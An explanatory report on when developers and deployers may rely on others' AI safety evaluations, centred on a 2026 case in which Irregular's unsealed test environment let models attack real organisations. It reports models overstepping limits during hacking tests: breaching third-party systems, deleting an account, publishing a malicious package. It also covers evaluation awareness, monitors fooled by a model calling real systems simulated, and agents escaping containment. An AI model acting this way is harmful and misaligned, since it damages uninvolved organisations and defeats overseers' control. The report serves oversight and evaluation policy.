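# When AI developers and deployers may rely on other parties' safety evaluations, and what evidence should end that reliance

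## What it means to presume that a safety evaluation is sound

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test or review of whether an AI model, or a system built on one, could cause serious harm. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model can guide a novice through laboratory work on a dangerous pathogen or break into a computer network. Others test for tendencies, such as a readiness to deceive users, or test whether the safeguards around a model hold when someone tries to get past them. Evaluators usually run the model in a *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software through which it acts. They also work on *elicitation*, which means trying to draw out the strongest performance or the worst behaviour the model can produce. If elicitation is weak, a low score is little evidence of what a determined user could get the model to do.

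Developers use safety evaluation results to decide whether to release a model. Deployers, the companies that use models in their own products and operations, use them to decide what to buy and where to use it. Many of these decision-makers are *relying parties*, meaning that they act on an evaluation they did not carry out. Few of them repeat it. *Third-party evaluation*, in the broad sense, means an assessment by anyone other than the party that relies on it, so a bank that accepts a model maker's own test results is relying on one. Industry documents usually reserve the phrase for evaluations by people outside the company that built the model. The narrower term for these people is *external evaluators*.

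### Who relies on whom

Developers rely on external evaluators. Before GPT-5's release in August 2025, outside organisations assessed its capacity for long autonomous work, its scheming and deception, its help with laboratory planning and its offensive hacking skills, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI also ran its own tests, so it did not rely on the outside results alone.

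Deployers rely on the maker of the model they use, and so do developers who build on someone else's model. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out that a company deploying a model needs evidence about its particular use, but rarely has the information from the developer that it would need to test that use.

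Evaluators, in turn, rely on the developer. An evaluator can seldom confirm on its own that the version it received is the one going on sale, or that the logs it reads are complete. In 2026, two nonprofits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, visited OpenAI to investigate how the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

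These dependencies can form a chain. A hospital may trust a developer's safety report, which relies on an external evaluator's finding, which depends on the developer's account of what it handed over. The hospital may then count the report and the finding as two independent sources, when both depend on the developer's account.

### The presumption, and who has to prove what

A *rebuttable presumption* is a rule under which people treat something as true until someone shows enough evidence against it. In common-law countries, for example, a court presumes a missing person dead after seven years without word, but drops the presumption if a witness proves a recent sighting. The *presumption of soundness* is a rebuttable presumption that another party's evaluation was competently done and is valid for its stated claim, so a relying party uses it without re-testing.

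A party that relies on a safety evaluation must first be able to show why the evaluator and the report deserved trust. Once it can, it doesn't have to prove the result again, and anyone who doubts the result must provide evidence. If that evidence is strong enough, the relying party must inquire, re-test or stop relying on the evaluation. Some legal rules remove the presumption when there is any credible contrary evidence, while others require the challenger to convince the court that the presumed fact is false. The choice between these standards matters a good deal for AI safety, because proof that an evaluation was wrong may arrive only after the harm has occurred.

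The courtroom analogy is also imperfect. A court has an opposing party with a strong reason to look for contrary evidence, but the people best placed to spot a defect in an AI safety evaluation are often the evaluator and the developer, who gain little by disclosing it. The presumption therefore makes sense only together with a duty to notice *red flags*, which are facts that need not prove an evaluation wrong but would lead a careful relying party to doubt it and inquire further.

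The presumption is also limited by the words "for its stated claim". If an evaluator reports that a model failed a given set of hacking tasks under given conditions, the presumption covers that statement but not the conclusion that the model is safe.

How many of an evaluator's results contrary evidence calls into question depends on the kind of fault it exposes. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 hacking tasks and reports that it solved 20. The answer key for one task turns out to be wrong, so the true figure is between 19 and 21. This is an *isolated defect*, a fault confined to one test, run or report, and it can be dealt with by a correction. Suppose instead that the harness cut off every attempt after 30 steps, when many of the tasks need 50. The model can then solve at least 20 tasks, but nobody knows how many more, and every other client whose models were tested with that harness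 has the same problem. This is a *systemic weakness*, a fault in an evaluator's methods, setup, competence or independence that is likely to affect many of its results. Either kind of fault may first appear as a single odd score, so telling them apart requires finding the cause. The distinction became a practical concern in 2026, when a faulty test environment at one evaluator, Irregular, affected four AI companies.

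### What reliance takes for granted

A party that relies on an evaluation assumes that the evaluator was competent, was independent, and had enough access and time. It also assumes that the test measured what it was supposed to measure and that the system tested matches the system in use.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, calls for expertise in AI systems, in statistics and in the hazard itself, such as biology for biological risks and security for hacking. Few organisations have all of this expertise. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified people that overlaps heavily with the staff and contractors of the leading developers, and they propose independent proficiency tests of the kind forensic laboratories use. Without such tests, a relying party has to judge an evaluator's competence largely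 by reputation.

An evaluator's independence depends partly on its financial ties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for mandatory disclosure of those ties, standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods when people move between industry and audit jobs. But evaluators and developers also often share friends, professional networks and a view of which risks matter, which these measures do not address. Kalkar and colleagues warn that this overlap can narrow what evaluators look for even when they act in good faith. They cite forensic science, which had to build safeguards against bias because expertise and good intentions did not prevent it.

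Access and time matter equally to what an evaluator can find. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave some testers early versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and let several read its chain of thought, the text a model produces before it answers. Testers who can read that text may catch a model underperforming on purpose, which the final answers alone would not reveal. METR and Redwood's investigation began as a two-day visit and grew to six days. There was so much material that the researchers handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they acknowledged was significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) emphasises that admission. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the admission comes from the researchers' own report.

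A competent and independent evaluator with ample access can still measure the wrong thing, a problem methodologists call a lack of construct validity. The Frontier Model Forum gives two examples. A test of pathogen knowledge may measure general microbiology and miss the ability to make a weapon, and a "capture the flag" hacking exercise may reward puzzle-solving over real attack skill. AI also presents a difficulty that few other tested products do, *evaluation awareness*, which is a model's recognising, or appearing to recognise, that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well because it detects a test, the results are accurate for test conditions but a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

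The last assumption concerns the *evaluation boundary*, meaning the model version, configuration, safeguards and use to which a finding applies. Kalkar and colleagues propose that each verification record state the version and its integrations, the permitted and excluded uses, the outside tools and data that influence the result, who has the authority to make decisions, and which elements the evaluator left out. They also say that a new version requires a new review. Brundage and colleagues say that some audit conclusions stay valid for only days or weeks. They propose that findings state the conditions under which they are valid and lapse automatically when those conditions fail.

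A mismatch differs from the other four failures because the evaluation may be flawless. Nothing has rebutted the presumption that it is sound, but that presumption does not cover the case at hand. A deployer can also detect a mismatch more easily than the other failures, provided the report states what the evaluator tested, because the deployer knows its own configuration and users.

### Third-party evaluation in late 2026

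A handful of organisations do most of the outside safety work on leading models. METR is known for measuring how long a task an AI agent can complete on its own. Apollo Research studies scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that a model's developers did not intend. Transluce, another nonprofit, builds tools for examining model behaviour, and the company Goodfire analyses what goes on inside models. Governments also take part through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers guidance for third-party evaluators. It dates only from July 2026, and the British government's AI Security Institute calls it the network's first such document (AISI, 2026). In August 2025 the rivals Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's public models, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic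 and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reported.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions of third-party assessments. *Confirmation* checks the developer's own work by re-running its tests, reviewing its methods or tracing its reasoning from results to conclusions. *Robustness* work checks the same safety claim with a different test, chosen by the assessor. *Supplementation* provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Re-running a test can expose a coding error, but it repeats any flaw in the original test's design. A methods review can expose such flaws but, as the Forum concedes, misses errors that appear only when the test runs. Supplementation may not provide a second opinion at all, since the outsider's test may be the only one. A deployer therefore learns little from reading that third parties assessed a model unless it also knows which of these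 functions they performed.

Brundage and colleagues approach the same problem by grading the confidence an audit can give on a scale of four assurance levels. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. Current practice peaks at level 1. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out materially significant deception by the company, and the paper describes levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. Anyone who relies on an outside evaluation today is therefore also relying on the developer's honesty towards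 the evaluator.

Developers pay for much of the outside safety evaluation of their models. OpenAI offers all its assessors compensation, either money or free use of its models, though some decline it. No payment depends on the results. The contract terms may matter more than the payment. According to contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, assessors needed written approval before publishing their work and had to treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

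The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 strained these arrangements. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators inside his company and wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee-like access". Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter from evaluators asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

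As late as 5 October, weeks after the pledges on publication, OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that reports would reveal trade secrets, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by firms new to the task. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information without seeking approval over the full text, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believed they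 were dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

More definite terms came on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They differ markedly from one assessor to the next:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models subvert the controls on them. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say that OpenAI declined.
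- Transluce has six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception. It takes no payment. OpenAI approves its staff and may request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward for successful actions) and sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.
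- Goodfire will help to monitor and debug training, with OpenAI's own researchers as its main audience.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the voluntary programme but finds that it falls short of what Altman promised.

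The clause in these agreements that lets evaluators disclose the limits of their work may be more useful to a relying party than the missing access, because a deployer can discount a finding only for gaps it knows about. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work in public.

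### The case for relying, and the case against

Re-testing is expensive and sometimes impossible. A faithful replication needs a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and scoring rules, and a lot of time and computing power. Even then, a different score may not mean that either run was wrong, because a model's answers vary between runs. For example, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, to a dangerous level in biology or hacking. Testing this took large-scale retraining that few organisations outside the biggest developers can run, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks instead of repeating the work. It changed the procedure in response to their comments.

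Security is another reason to rely on existing evaluations. Some tests require a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful, and each new team that receives one adds a way for it to leak. Few people can do this work, so repeating a test also takes their time away from tests that nobody has done. Regulators in older fields have used similar reasoning to set up formal arrangements for *mutual recognition*, in which authorities accept each other's tests, inspections or decisions instead of repeating them.

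The case against reliance starts with evaluators' dependence on developers. Kalkar and colleagues argue that independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a small group of companies, because the developer controls the terms whether it commissions the work or merely opts in. The best evidence comes from evaluators themselves. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave. But according to Reuters, they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. The prospect of losing access can therefore affect how an evaluator words a finding, even if nobody suppresses it.

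Standards are the other weak point. In a field with settled methods, a relying party can justify its trust by pointing to compliance with them. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, concedes that the lack of technical standards makes results from different assessors hard to compare. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that most AI-specific risk management standards predate today's general-purpose models and address narrower systems. Stable scientific agreement is also lacking, and audit laws have only begun to address these problems. The proposed remedies call for some caution too, because *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors on the staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to do more of the auditing it recommends.

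These objections are serious, but they bear more on how easily reliance should end than on whether to rely at all. A deployer that has no biologists and cannot see the training data cannot replace the evaluation with its own. It can rely on the evaluation, ask for more evidence, or decide not to use the model. If it relies on the evaluation, it can still adjust how much contrary evidence it requires before it stops, and it should require less when its grounds for trust were weak.

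Four questions therefore apply to any arrangement of this kind, in AI or in fields that have faced the problem for longer. Who relies on whom? Is the trust based on a track record, an accreditation, a treaty or habit? What evidence rebuts the presumption that the evaluation is sound, and who has to bring that evidence? Must the relying party then ask for an explanation, re-test, discount the result, or stop relying on that evaluator altogether?

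## One evaluator's faulty test environment at four AI companies

Between January and July 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations while being tested on hacking fictional ones. All four developers used test environments run by Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv formerly known as Pattern Labs. Irregular had left test machines connected to the internet, and none of the developers is known to have noticed before late July.

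The developers relied on Irregular for test results and for containment, which means keeping whatever a model does during a test inside the test. Containment is important in hacking tests because evaluators switch off the safeguards that normally block attacks, so they can see what the underlying model can do.

The public case for trusting Irregular rested mostly on its reputation. It raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, and its clients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026). A list of well-known clients is good evidence of quality only if those clients check the work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had depended largely on the environment's configuration and had no adequate process for verifying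 that the environment was sealed.

### The promised isolation and the open connection

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the evaluator builds a network for an invented company and hides secret information there, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Irregular explains in its 14 August report, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, that it usually runs thousands of these simulations on the model due for release and at least one other for comparison, and that it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run them.

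Anthropic's models received prompts saying that they were in a simulation without internet access. OpenAI's models also received instructions saying that they had no internet access, and OpenAI (2026) says the test environment was meant to be isolated. In both cases, however, the machines could reach the open internet. Anthropic's prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag, so they did not rule out real targets.

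In one scenario, Irregular's engineers chose a company name that happened to belong to a real, little-known website. Irregular normally checks invented names against existing companies, but its check missed this one. This added to the danger because a model that failed to find the flag inside the simulation could search for the company by name, find the live site and attack that instead.

The companies have not described the cause consistently. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first public disclosure, attributes the open connection both to a "misunderstanding" between Anthropic and Irregular and to a "misconfiguration". A written specification would have exposed a misunderstanding about whether the environment should be sealed. But if both companies wanted it sealed and Irregular misconfigured it, only a test of the network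 would have caught the error. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, citing time pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Irregular also plans to document each test's setup jointly with its customers to prevent misunderstandings, which suggests that both problems played a part.

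### What the models did

Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July, and Anthropic added a fourth on 9 September. Together they involved seven runs and four versions of its model Claude:

- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. In between, it found a route to the internet and gained administrator access to a third party's machine.
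- Claude Opus 4.7 came upon the real company with the fictional company's name, in four separate runs. It obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In the most aggressive run it deleted a user account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran the package before the registry removed it within the hour. The model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
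- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It scanned roughly 9,000 other targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped after it identified the company as real.

Less is public about the other developers. OpenAI's model exploited a basic weakness in a real website with the same name as the fictional target, then used credentials it had found to operate the site. EconoTimes reported that a pre-release version of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a vulnerability in early July and changed a website's database. Google's Gemini reached systems at three companies during a test in May.

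Irregular says it has no evidence that any customer's own systems were breached. The organisations harmed had no part in the tests and no way to protect themselves from a mistake in them. Of the first three organisations that Claude had attacked, Anthropic could initially reach two, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Two other incidents from the same summer had different causes. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after escaping from OpenAI's test environment. In the British AI Security Institute's tests, some models exceeded their remit using internet access that the institute had deliberately given them. In Irregular's environment, the models had no barrier to break, and nobody had meant to leave the internet connection open.

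### Half a year undetected, seven weeks of disclosures

Anthropic found the fault, but it looked for it only because of OpenAI's accident. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. On 23 July Anthropic began to review transcripts of its own hacking tests, found suspicious ones the same day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, so evidence of the fault had been in its transcripts for months.

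Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July and began contacting the three organisations its models had attacked. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. The public learned of the breaches at the four companies one at a time, but *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed they were all part of the same issue and that it informed the relevant developers in late July.

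| Developer | Affected runs | How the developer learned | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January; April and later | Its own review, 23–24 July; the January run in August | 30 July; the January run on 9 September |
| OpenAI | No date given | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Early July | From Irregular, late July | By 10 August |
| Google | May | From Irregular, late July | 18 September |

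The date for Meta is the date of an entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), which already links Meta's case to OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

Irregular left each client to make its own announcement and said it held back its own report out of respect for their disclosure processes. It wrote in the report that it had waited for comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not confirm its incidents until five weeks after the report came out. Elsewhere Irregular wrote of "some of the relevant parties", which fits the dates better. When asked whether the publicly known companies were the only ones affected, Irregular said its investigation was continuing and it could not give further details, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

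An evaluator has legitimate reasons to withhold details, since it owes its clients confidentiality and an attacked organisation needs time to repair its systems before the attack draws attention. But Irregular could have announced on 30 July, without naming anyone, that a shared test environment had been faulty and between which dates. In August, people relying on Gemini's results from these tests had no public indication that the problem also affected Google.

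Because the disclosures were staggered, readers could also easily mistake one misconfigured environment for four separate failures. As Constantin points out, four laboratories losing control of four models would show what models can do, whereas this was a problem with managing a supplier. Readers who made that mistake would have overestimated how often test environments fail and underestimated how much the industry depended on this one.

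### What a review of 141,006 runs could show

Anthropic's retrospective review is the most detailed evidence on the incidents. It covered 141,006 runs in which the company believed that Claude could have obtained internet access during a cyber evaluation. Anthropic used an AI-driven search to try to find every run at risk, so these runs were not a random sample. It counted six that ended in unauthorised access to a real organisation, about one in 23,500.

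The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained the January incident. Anthropic discovered this in August while gathering material for METR, which it had approached about an independent investigation. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including non-cyber tests and training runs. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

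The larger search makes it unlikely that Anthropic missed another break-in on the same scale. It can't rule one out, because AI systems did the reading and a model's own account of events can mislead them. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. The figure rose to about 50% when Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results.

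The review counted break-ins across all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations, so six runs in 141,006 is not a failure rate for Irregular's environment. The review did not establish how many runs had an open connection, or in how many Claude used it without attacking anyone, for instance to download a tool. It covered only Claude, so it could not show how often the same fault had affected other clients' models.

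In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had reason to think that everything they met was part of the exercise. It withdrew that judgement in September. When researchers showed the system outputs from the Mythos 5 run one at a time to separate copies of the model, those copies classed 79% of them as likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards finishing the task, and acknowledged that it had seen no warning of misbehaviour this serious in its testing before release. A relying party that had accepted the July explanation would have blamed Irregular for the whole problem.

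Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR has an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to hear confidential information from employees.

### Contained tests and valid scores

A test's containment and the validity of its scores are separate issues. Containment failed in every run with an open connection, even when the model never used it. A run in which the model left the connection unused provides some evidence about the model's behavior but does not show that the barrier worked.

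Validity is harder to judge, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures contain little information about it. The results were presented as scores a model had reached without internet access. That description was false for any run with a live connection, although the score may still have been close to what the model would have reached without one.

Internet access can raise or lower a model's score. A model that can go online may download tools or look up known weaknesses, and so solve tasks it would have failed in isolation. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled access because real attackers use the internet. A score obtained that way may be a better estimate of real-world danger, but it is not fairly comparable with the score of a model that had no access. But a model that spends hours attacking the wrong company will not find the flag, and the evaluator will record a failure. In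 a safety test, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because the developer may release the model with weaker safeguards.

The transcripts also showed validity problems unrelated to the internet. The internal research model's target was set to run for 24 hours, but the runs in these incidents lasted up to about 34 hours. The early version of Opus 4.6 had disabled its own target. Failure to capture the flag in either run is therefore not evidence that the model lacked the skill. Anthropic regularly runs these evaluations before release, and the public learned of the unavailable targets only because the break-ins led people to read the transcripts.

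A client with good logs can often estimate, without repeating the test, how much a fault affected the results. Suppose an evaluator reported that a model succeeded in 12 of 100 attempts without internet access, and the client later learns that the connection was open. According to the logs, 3 of the 12 successes used the internet, and 5 of the 88 failures had an unreachable target. Excluding those 5 leaves 95 valid attempts. Without internet access, the model would have succeeded in 9 to 12 of them, or 9.5% to 12.6%, assuming that no other failed attempt lost time online, so the reported 12% is still usable. If 9 of the 12 successes had used the internet, the range would be 3.2% to 12.6%, and the client would probably need a new test.

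Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reported such a recalculation in its disclosures. The effect on scores may well have been small, but Irregular's statement that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations does not establish that, because it excludes runs in which a model used the connection harmlessly.

### An isolated defect or a systemic weakness

Irregular says that all the disclosures stem from one issue in a single evaluation scenario, and that it resolved the issue before anything became public. It also says the incidents were hard to spot because they usually happened late in a simulation, often after hundreds of steps.

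The Record noted that Irregular's report again gave no total number of incidents and used terms such as "several" and "a handful". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that it was not what he thought of as a technical report and contained "a lot of marketing spin". Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that he also accused the company of ambiguous wording that made several compromises sound like one.

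Anthropic's findings are hard to reconcile with a single scenario. Its three July incidents each involved a different fictional exercise. The January incident came from another challenge in the same environment, where the early Opus 4.6 found the route to the internet that the internal research model later used. The unlucky company name explains what happened with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's model, but not the malicious package or the two models that lost their targets.

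Irregular's phrase "one underlying issue" is reasonable if it refers to the open network connection. But a network fault shared by several exercises is a systemic weakness, because it undermines every test that uses the affected configuration. This one lasted at least six months and affected four clients, and neither Irregular's monitoring nor Anthropic's caught it. The small number of runs that ended in a break-in shows that models seldom looked for a way out, not that the fault was rare.

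Irregular has a fair point that hacking tests are hard to monitor. Ordinary security software raises an alarm at signs of an attack, and almost everything in a hacking test looks like one, so a harmful action is hard to pick out from thousands of legitimate ones. But checking whether a supposedly sealed machine can load a public web page doesn't require reading attack logs.

This weakness casts doubt on how Irregular set up and supervised its environments, but much less on its knowledge of hacking or its ability to write a good test. Anthropic would not have avoided such errors by doing all the work itself. When it examined its recent internal evaluations, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

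The news of 30 July gave Irregular's other clients enough reason to suspend the presumption that results depending on isolation were sound, even without proof that their own runs had gone wrong. Irregular was in the best position to know which runs had used the faulty configuration, so it had the burden of showing that a particular result was unaffected. In the meantime, clients could still rely on results that did not depend on isolation.

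### What the clients could have checked

In its July disclosure, Anthropic listed precautions that either company could have taken, including validating every path to the internet before the tests began, monitoring logs in real time and reviewing transcripts more thoroughly. The first takes little work. Someone tries to reach an outside address from inside the test environment, and if the attempt succeeds, the evaluation does not start. Anthropic stated in its own prompt that there was no internet access, but it had not verified this.

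A client that knew the fictional company's name could also have looked it up. Irregular points out that this check goes out of date because people keep registering new domains, so someone has to repeat it before each round of tests. Reviewing transcripts would have required more work. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of them afterward, and a small sample will usually miss events this rare.

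It is less clear what the other three developers could have seen at the time. Meta's security team later went through more than 10,000 records of its model's activity, so it had material to examine. But no client could have discovered alone that the same fault had affected a competitor. That information had to come from Irregular, which did not have it until Anthropic raised the alarm.

### Suspension, repair and the right to look back

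Nobody announced a permanent break with Irregular, and both Anthropic and OpenAI said they looked forward to working with it further. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and had resumed them by 31 August under new conditions. An evaluator that tests such models with reduced safeguards must now commit to the following:

- The test runs in a hardened environment that has no internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies the configuration before every evaluation.
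- Before the test, the model itself tries to escape from the environment under close human supervision.
- The evaluator confirms that each challenge is solvable in principle.
- The prompt states what the model may and may not attack.
- A monitor follows the run continuously and ends it if the model goes out of bounds.

Anthropic also wants evaluators to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). A false description gives a model reason to treat a real website as part of the simulation, while an instruction applies whether or not the connection is open. Anthropic's later experiments lend this some support. When researchers replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 run, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of cases. A domain record showing that the company was real hardly changed the figure, but an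 explicit note prohibiting access reduced it to zero. Instructions can become less effective after a few turns, so an evaluator also needs the sealed network and the monitor. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came right before the model's next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, reviewed its logs and expanded its manual checks of what models do during tests. It set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment and plans to revalidate environments before each run. It has also promised a white paper on safe testing but had not announced a publication date by early November. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, isolation, stop conditions and incident notification with outside testers. After its own incident, the AI Security Institute suspended its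 highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most activity around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Most of these measures are meant to prevent another open connection. They don't address results a client already holds when a fault is discovered months later. A commentary in SC Media proposes contract terms between evaluator and client to deal with this. The evaluator would keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the environment, the network access actually in force, the list of targets and the model's safeguards. It would have to notify a client of any material defect in a configuration used in the client's runs, even if the defect was found during someone else's test. The client could also require the evaluator to trace the client's past runs and report which had used the faulty configuration.

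With such terms in place, Irregular's clients, including any never publicly named, would have been entitled to specific answers in late July. Large developers may get those answers anyway through close relations with an evaluator. Smaller customers have less leverage and, according to the commentary, would benefit most. The terms also give the evaluator a reason to keep good records from the start, because logs expire and staff can seldom reconstruct an old configuration from memory.

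For the scheme to work, the evaluator must measure the network during each run and record the result. If it only restates that the environment was isolated, the record will be wrong whenever isolation failed, which is when a client needs it. The scheme also covers only the evaluator's own customers. A bank or hospital that relies on a developer's safety report has no contract with the evaluator, so it would learn that a result came from a faulty environment only if the developer chose to pass on the notice or if its own contract with the developer required that.

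## Test scores that did not mean what they seemed to mean

Irregular's fault was in the environment around its tests. A score can also mislead when the environment works as planned, if the test measures something other than what readers think it does. The best-documented cases are SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, two coding benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks used to compare models). Neither is a safety test, but developers use coding scores when judging how dangerous a model might be.

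### How a coding score becomes safety evidence

A model that can carry out long software projects alone might also speed up AI research with little human supervision. OpenAI therefore tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. When it introduced the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI wrote that this tracking must include carefully examining the evaluations, because they could underestimate or overestimate performance in important risk categories.

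Anthropic sets thresholds on benchmark tasks in advance. If a model stays below them, the company concludes that the model has not reached the next danger level and needs no stricter safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the tests of autonomy include a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.6 roughly reached the thresholds, so its scores could not rule out the next danger level. Anthropic relied mainly on impressions of the model's work on long tasks and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. The company kept the safeguards at their existing level.

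*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out conditions for inferring from a low test score that a model is safe. Success at the test task must be necessary for success at the dangerous task, and the evaluators must have drawn out the model's full ability. A benchmark that marks correct work as wrong violates the first condition, because a model can fail it and still have the skill. A score that is too low is the more serious error here, as in Irregular's hacking tests, although a score that is too high is worse for a deployer choosing a coding assistant.

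### Two audits of SWE-bench

Each problem in the original SWE-bench comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and writes its own fix, which must pass hidden tests. Some of these tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

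By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or of the problems. It picked out the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they flagged. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the results. A problem counted as faulty if its tests or description made it extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. That was true of 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

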